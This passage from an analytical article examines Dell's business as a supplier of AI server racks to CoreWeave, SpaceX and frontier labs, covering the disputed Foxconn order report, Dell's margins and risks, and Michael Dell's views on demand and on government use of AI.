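The new rack again links 72 GPUs and uses liquid cooling, but Dell builds it as a new model, the PowerEdge XE9812. CoreWeave said it had a "fully working" system online. The system came almost 11 months after the first GB300 rack, compared with seven months between the GB200 and the GB300.

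Dell later said that it was the first company to ship Vera Rubin rack systems, while Converge Digest placed it "among the first" server makers to do so. If Dell was first with three generations in a row, that suggests its early access to Nvidia's chips didn't depend on one lucky allocation, though it doesn't show how many racks CoreWeave received.

Other GPU clouds also buy from Dell. In May 2026, IREN ordered $1.6 billion of Dell's Blackwell systems, which made up less than 3% of the orders Dell booked from May to July. Most of the other orders in the backlog have no publicly named buyer.

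The newest way for Dell's servers to reach frontier labs is through SpaceX, which bought machines for its own lab and now rents them to others. This makes SpaceX a GPU cloud as well as a frontier developer. Dell is paid when SpaceX buys the servers, while the monthly fees from Anthropic, Google and Reflection go to SpaceX. Dell gains from those fees only if SpaceX uses them to buy more Dell racks.

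No public source shows which tenant uses Dell's racks. Colossus contains machines from both Dell and Supermicro, and the published rental terms give the number of GPUs but not the maker of the servers. If Anthropic had taken every GPU at the original site, which is a possible reading of Saleem's numbers, it would almost certainly be using some Dell servers. But the prospectus refers only to selected capacity, and SpaceX could have kept any part of the site for itself.

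Dell also has partnerships with OpenAI and Google on products for business customers, but these are not evidence that either lab trains its models on Dell's servers.

### The $52 billion Foxconn story

In July 2026 Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* reported that SpaceX planned to install more than 13,000 GB300 racks, for a total of $52 billion, and had hired the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, also known as Hon Hai, to build them, according to 香港中通社's *馬斯克否認台灣鴻海集團拿下SpaceX订单* (2026) ("Musk denies that Taiwan's Hon Hai won a SpaceX order"). The report suggested that Dell was losing its place as a SpaceX supplier.

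That total was an estimate, not the value of a contract. It was calculated from 13,000 racks at $4 million each, and the widely repeated figure of 936,000 GPUs from the same racks at 72 GPUs each. Both figures therefore depend on one unconfirmed rack count. Saleem noted that it was also unclear whether Foxconn would build all the racks or share the work with other server makers.

On 20 July, Musk replied to an X post in which a user named Andrew Curran had summarised the report. His whole reply was "This is Fake News", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'This Is Fake News'* (2026). Curran then deleted the post.

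News outlets differed over what Musk had denied. Hsiao (2026), in *Musk brands US$52 billion SpaceX-Foxconn Nvidia server order 'fake news'*, interpreted his reply as a denial that SpaceX had placed the order, while the Hong Kong report described it as a denial that Foxconn had won it. His four words are consistent with both readings, and also with a real purchase whose size or supplier the newspaper got wrong.

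The reported size and timing of the deliveries seem hard to reconcile with SpaceX's expected spending. Saleem reported that deliveries would run from the last quarter of 2026 into the first quarter of 2027, so an even split would put $26 billion of servers in each. SpaceX had already spent at least $45.5 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and analysts quoted by Gerut expected about $70 billion for the year. That leaves at most about $24.5 billion for everything SpaceX buys in the last quarter, including rockets and satellites. However, SpaceX might pay some of the bill later or lease the machines.

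Power would have been another obstacle. A GB200 rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, so 13,000 racks would need 1.6 to 1.8 gigawatts. That same month, Quiroz-Gutierrez put the combined capacity of the two Colossus sites at about 1 gigawatt.

Investors seem to have treated the story as a modest threat to Dell. Scott (2026) reported in *Dell (NYSE* that Dell's shares fell overnight and then rose 0.4% in early trading after Musk's reply, while Supermicro's rose 0.8%. Scott called both companies SpaceX's traditional suppliers of AI servers. The Taiwanese report said they had held all of SpaceX's server business until then, which is probably too strong given HPE's earlier contract with X.

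### How many of SpaceX's GPUs came from Dell

Saleem reports that Colossus 2 has more than 550,000 GB200s and GB300s. Together with the 220,000 at the original site, that makes about 770,000 GPUs, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported a plan to reach 1 million. The 770,000 figure may be too high. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that Colossus 2 draws about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rack. At that rate, 550,000 GPUs would use the full gigawatt and leave nothing for the first site. Some of the GPUs counted may have been on order or awaiting power.

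If the total is right, Anthropic and Google have together rented about 435,000 GPUs, or 56% of the hardware that Musk assembled for Grok, which competes with their models. That share doesn't include GPUs rented to Reflection.

Dell's share can only be estimated from the two orders that became public. It supplied perhaps a third to a half of the first 100,000 GPUs, and the reported $5 billion order would have bought another 72,000 to 97,000. Together, that makes 105,000 to 147,000 GPUs, or 14% to 19% of the 770,000. The true share could be lower if xAI never took the whole $5 billion order, or much higher if Dell received much of the $15.8 billion that SpaceX spent on AI in the second quarter of 2026.

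## How much profit and influence the server maker has

Dell's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with US regulators, shows that between February and April 2026 the company spent 86 cents of every dollar of product revenue on the products themselves. Most of what Dell spends on an AI server goes toward Nvidia's GPUs.

### Why the margin fell and then recovered

Dell's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods and services sold, was 17.8% that quarter, down from 21.1% a year earlier. Over the same period, AI servers grew from 8% of revenue to 37%, and Dell attributed the lower margin mainly to that shift.

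Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Dell's AI boom is real, but so is the profit margin hit*, that lower gross margins "indicate worse unit economics", meaning that Dell keeps less of each sale. He said investors should allow for this unless it proved temporary. James Fish, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Sandler, told her that a lower margin matters only if growth stops adding gross profit in dollars. Dell's growth was still adding gross profit, which rose by 58% to $7.8 billion, while its operating expenses, such as salaries, marketing and research, rose by only 9%.

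In *SpaceX and CoreWeave Helped Turn Dell Into an AI Rocket*, Ehsan (2026) blamed the fall in Dell's margin on the bargaining power of giant buyers. This is plausible, since a company ordering a thousand identical racks can ask several server makers for a price. But Dell's overall margin would have fallen even without new discounts, because AI servers earn less profit per dollar of sales than its other products and made up more of its sales. The prices in the large contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much each effect contributed.

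The gross margin had recovered by the third quarter. CBINEWS reports operating income of $7,442 million on revenue of $54,937 million, and 凤凰网's *戴尔第三财季营收549亿美元增103%，AI服务器收入220亿美元、订单积压1323亿* (2026) ("Dell's third-quarter revenue up 103% to $54.9 billion, AI server revenue $22 billion, backlog $132.3 billion") reports operating expenses of $4,117 million. Adding operating income and expenses gives a gross profit of $11.6 billion, or 21.0% of revenue.

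That is almost exactly the 21.1% that Dell's finance chief reported in the company's *Management Commentary* for the same quarter a year earlier, on a slightly different accounting basis. AI servers had nearly doubled their share of revenue in that year, to 40%, so something else must have become much more profitable.

### Ordinary servers and the price of memory

The most likely explanation is ordinary servers, the machines that run company databases and websites. Dell's revenue from these and from networking equipment rose from $8.5 billion in the first quarter to $15.0 billion in the third. In its first-quarter filing, Dell attributed this business's growth mainly to higher selling prices, at a time when AI demand had made memory chips scarce and expensive.

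If a server maker raises its prices only enough to cover more expensive memory, its margin falls. Suppose a server costs Dell $9,000 and sells for $10,000, a margin of 10%. If memory adds $5,000 to the cost and Dell raises the price by the same amount, it still makes $1,000, but the margin drops below 7%. To increase its margin, Dell must raise prices by a larger percentage than its costs rise, or charge the new price for servers containing memory it bought earlier for less. It could do either while customers wanted more servers than it could build.

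The effect shows up in the operating margin of Dell's server and storage division, the Infrastructure Solutions Group. This margin, which also accounts for operating expenses, was 10.5% in the first quarter. It was about 17% in the third, when Dell reported operating income of $7.1 billion on revenue of $42.0 billion. A year earlier it had been 12.4%, according to MarketWatch's *Dell's stock rises as the AI boom helps sales more than double* (2026).

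Dell publishes revenue for AI servers but not profit. The 17% margin covers AI servers, ordinary servers, networking and storage together, so it can't be read as the margin on a rack for Colossus. After Dell reported results in November 2025, Futurum Group put AI server margins in the mid-single digits. For both quarters, the table shows what the division must have earned on everything else at several possible AI margins.

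| Assumed margin on AI servers | Margin on the division's other sales, February to April 2026 | Margin on the division's other sales, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 19% | 31% |
| 6% | 16% | 29% |
| 10% | 11% | 25% |

In every row, the margin on ordinary servers, networking and storage rises steeply within six months. AI servers seem unlikely to have produced the improvement, because if the other products had stayed at 16%, the AI margin would have had to triple from 6% to about 18%. Dell credited its second-quarter profit growth to pricing discipline, storage and costs that grew more slowly than sales.

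Damodaran's worry about AI servers probably still holds, even though Dell's total margin has recovered. High prices for ordinary servers are offsetting weaker margins on AI servers, and those prices may not last once memory is plentiful again. Investors were also nervous about margins. Dell's shares fell about 12% on 24 November, before it published its results, partly because HPE had given a disappointing margin forecast the day before.

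At a 5% margin, Dell would make $200,000 on a $4 million rack and $250 million on the reported $5 billion xAI order. That margin is thin, but Dell ties up little of its own money because its suppliers in effect finance the work. At the start of May it owed them $45.3 billion, more than the $40.9 billion it held in inventory and unpaid customer bills.

The arrangement has become riskier as Dell stockpiles parts. Its inventories reached $29.4 billion at the end of October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Dell Technologies Q3 2027* (2026), compared with $10.4 billion in January. If memory prices fell sharply, Dell could be left with parts for which it had paid more than its competitors were then paying.

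### The customer that made up 12% of revenue

One customer provided 12% of Dell's revenue in FY26, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the company's annual accounts. No customer reached 10% in either of the two previous years. Dell doesn't name the customer, but nearly all of that 12% came from the server and storage division.

Dell's forecast of $202.0 billion for FY27 is 78% above the previous year, which implies revenue of about $113.5 billion in FY26. The customer's 12% share was therefore about $13.6 billion, or between $13.1 billion and $14.2 billion allowing for rounding in the percentage. If the customer bought only AI servers, it accounted for 55% of Dell's AI server revenue that year. The share could be lower, because the purchases may have included storage and ordinary servers.

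Losing such a customer would hurt Dell's sales more than its profit. At a 5% margin, $13.6 billion of AI servers earns about $0.7 billion in profit. A customer failing to pay is a more serious risk, since an unpaid $1 billion bill would wipe out the profit on $20 billion of sales. Dell has told investors that most of its AI revenue came from relatively few large customers and cloud companies, and that their purchases generally involve more credit. Yet at the start of May it had set aside only $77 million for bad debts on the $25.9 billion customers owed, the same amount as in January, when they owed about a third less.

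### Whether server makers are a bottleneck

If only a few companies can build these machines, they might be able to decide which labs grow and how fast. SpaceX warned in its prospectus that the supply of servers and network equipment was "limited to a small number of qualified suppliers", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX admits it can't find enough chips for orbital AI yet*. This offers some support for the idea, but prospectuses list even remote risks, and the same sentence stresses GPUs and other specialised components in particular.

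Dell's speed is a better argument for its importance. At the rate Google pays SpaceX, a GB300 rack earns about $20,000 a day before costs. If a slower supplier delivered the rack ten days late, SpaceX would lose revenue equal to Dell's estimated profit on it. For 1,000 racks, each week of delay would cost SpaceX about $140 million in revenue.

Dell's mid-single-digit margin counts against the bottleneck argument. If Dell could reliably deliver weeks before anyone else, it should be able to charge much more. The low margin suggests that buyers think they can get similar service elsewhere, although Dell may also be keeping prices low to win market share.

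Buyers have acted as if they can choose between server makers. xAI divided the first Colossus racks between Dell and Supermicro, and X gave its $1 billion order to HPE. SpaceX told investors that it buys all its GPUs by individual purchase order and has no long-term contracts with its direct chip suppliers. If it buys servers the same way, it can take its next order to another company. But in a shortage, a supplier with no long-term commitment to SpaceX can also sell its machines to someone else.

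Dell also depends on a limited number of contract manufacturers to assemble some of its products. It buys components, sells them to these manufacturers without recording a profit, and earns its money when it sells the finished product. At the end of January the manufacturers owed Dell $13.2 billion for components, up from $5.4 billion a year earlier, and three of them owed most of it. A very large buyer could try to deal with such manufacturers directly, as the biggest cloud companies already do. The report that SpaceX had hired Foxconn described this kind of arrangement, though Musk called the report fake.

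In a Bloomberg television interview in March 2026, Michael Dell listed memory, advanced chips, electricity, and the equipment to supply that electricity as constraints. He didn't mention server assembly. Nvidia and the memory makers can limit how many racks anyone builds, but a buyer that Dell turns away can still go to Supermicro or HPE.

Inventory and commitments to suppliers give some sense of the difference between Nvidia and Dell. Tom's Hardware put Nvidia's inventory, purchase commitments and prepayments at $145 billion. Dell's purchase obligations were $20.8 billion at the start of May, and its $15.1 billion of inventory brings the total to about $36 billion. Dell's total is understated because it excludes some long-term agreements under which Dell and its suppliers will set prices later.

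Those agreements may be Dell's main source of influence. Michael Dell told Bloomberg that "we've got our arms around a lot of supply", and in a memory shortage a company with guaranteed deliveries can finish racks that a smaller competitor can't. Dell could then decide which customers to supply first. This gives it some power over delivery times, particularly with smaller GPU clouds that have few other options, but much less with a buyer as large as SpaceX.

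### What Dell checks before it accepts an order

Dell has more orders than it can fill, so it can turn some customers away. Clarke said Dell vets its backlog for "customer quality and access to capital, land and power". He added that Dell was "highly selective" about the newer GPU clouds it works with and those companies' customers.

Checking a buyer's capital, land and power protects Dell's business, because a buyer without capital may not pay and one without land or power can't switch the machines on. Checking a GPU cloud's own customers also protects Dell, since the cloud needs their rent to pay Dell.

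None of the criteria Clarke listed concerns what the buyer will do with the machines. For example, Dell doesn't claim to ask whether a lab tests its models for dangerous abilities or has a plan for stopping a training run. Its sales contracts and export law may restrict use separately. Michael Dell told Bloomberg that the company has "various controls and systems" to make sure it sells to authorised users, but these check who the buyer is.

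Dell could in principle add safety conditions to its sales. They would have most effect if Nvidia or the other server makers adopted them too, because otherwise a lab that Dell turned away could order elsewhere. Enforcing the conditions after delivery would be even harder. SpaceX can end its rentals to other labs, but once Dell has sold a rack, its only leverage is support, spare parts and the customer's hope of buying more.

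### Michael Dell on demand and overbuilding

Michael Dell told CNBC in October 2025 that the building boom would eventually go too far, saying "I'm sure at some point there'll be too many of these things built," but he saw no sign of it yet. *Billionaire PC tycoon Michael Dell is riding the AI gold rush* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports him saying that customers were using equipment as soon as it arrived and that many were struggling to get enough electricity into their buildings. In March 2026 he told Bloomberg that demand was still ahead of supply.

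He has an obvious interest in saying so. Osmonbekov put his wealth at $217 billion in June 2026, after a steep rise in Dell's share price. But so far, events have supported his view more than the sceptics'. In the week of the CNBC interview, Dell forecast revenue growth of 7% to 9% a year for four years, and it now expects 78% in FY27. When xAI had more capacity than Grok needed, rival labs quickly rented the excess.

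The best reason for doubt is that the orders a supplier sees reflect what buyers expect to need. Labs and GPU clouds that fear a shortage will order early and in large quantities, which makes demand look strongest just before it weakens. In the same week as the CNBC interview, the Bank of England gave a related warning that share prices looked stretched and could fall if AI had less impact than investors hoped. A year of record orders doesn't resolve that concern, because customers have yet to show they can earn enough from the machines to keep buying them at this rate.

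### Who should decide how AI is used

The March interview came days after Anthropic sued to block the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

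Michael Dell declined to judge the Pentagon's decision, but said he didn't think a company could "dictate to a sovereign government what it does with its tools" and that this wasn't a workable model. Bloomberg Law's *Dell Says Companies Can’t Tell Government How to Use Their Tech* (2026) noted that he made the remark without naming Anthropic.

Michael Dell again had a commercial interest. He called the government "our largest customer" while sitting beside Dario Gil, an under secretary at the US Department of Energy, for which Dell is building a supercomputer called Doudna. (His remark doesn't establish that the government is the 12% customer in Dell's accounts.) As a government supplier, the company has little to gain from defending another supplier's right to set conditions.

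There is still a serious argument on his side. Voters can remove a government but have no say over how a technology company is run, and an army can't easily plan around tools whose maker may object to a mission. The strongest reply is that a company that refuses to sell on certain terms isn't dictating anything, since the government can buy elsewhere. According to Pirate Wires, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also argued that the law has not "caught up" with some of the dangers of AI, and that for now the developers are the people who see the technology up close. If he is right, "any lawful use" could include uses that legislators would have banned had they understood them.

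Amodei's argument applies less well to a server maker than to a lab. Anthropic trains Claude and can study what it does, but Dell may never learn which model runs on a rack it delivers. Dell would have to rely on what its customers said about their models, or on inspections that a frontier lab would be reluctant to allow.
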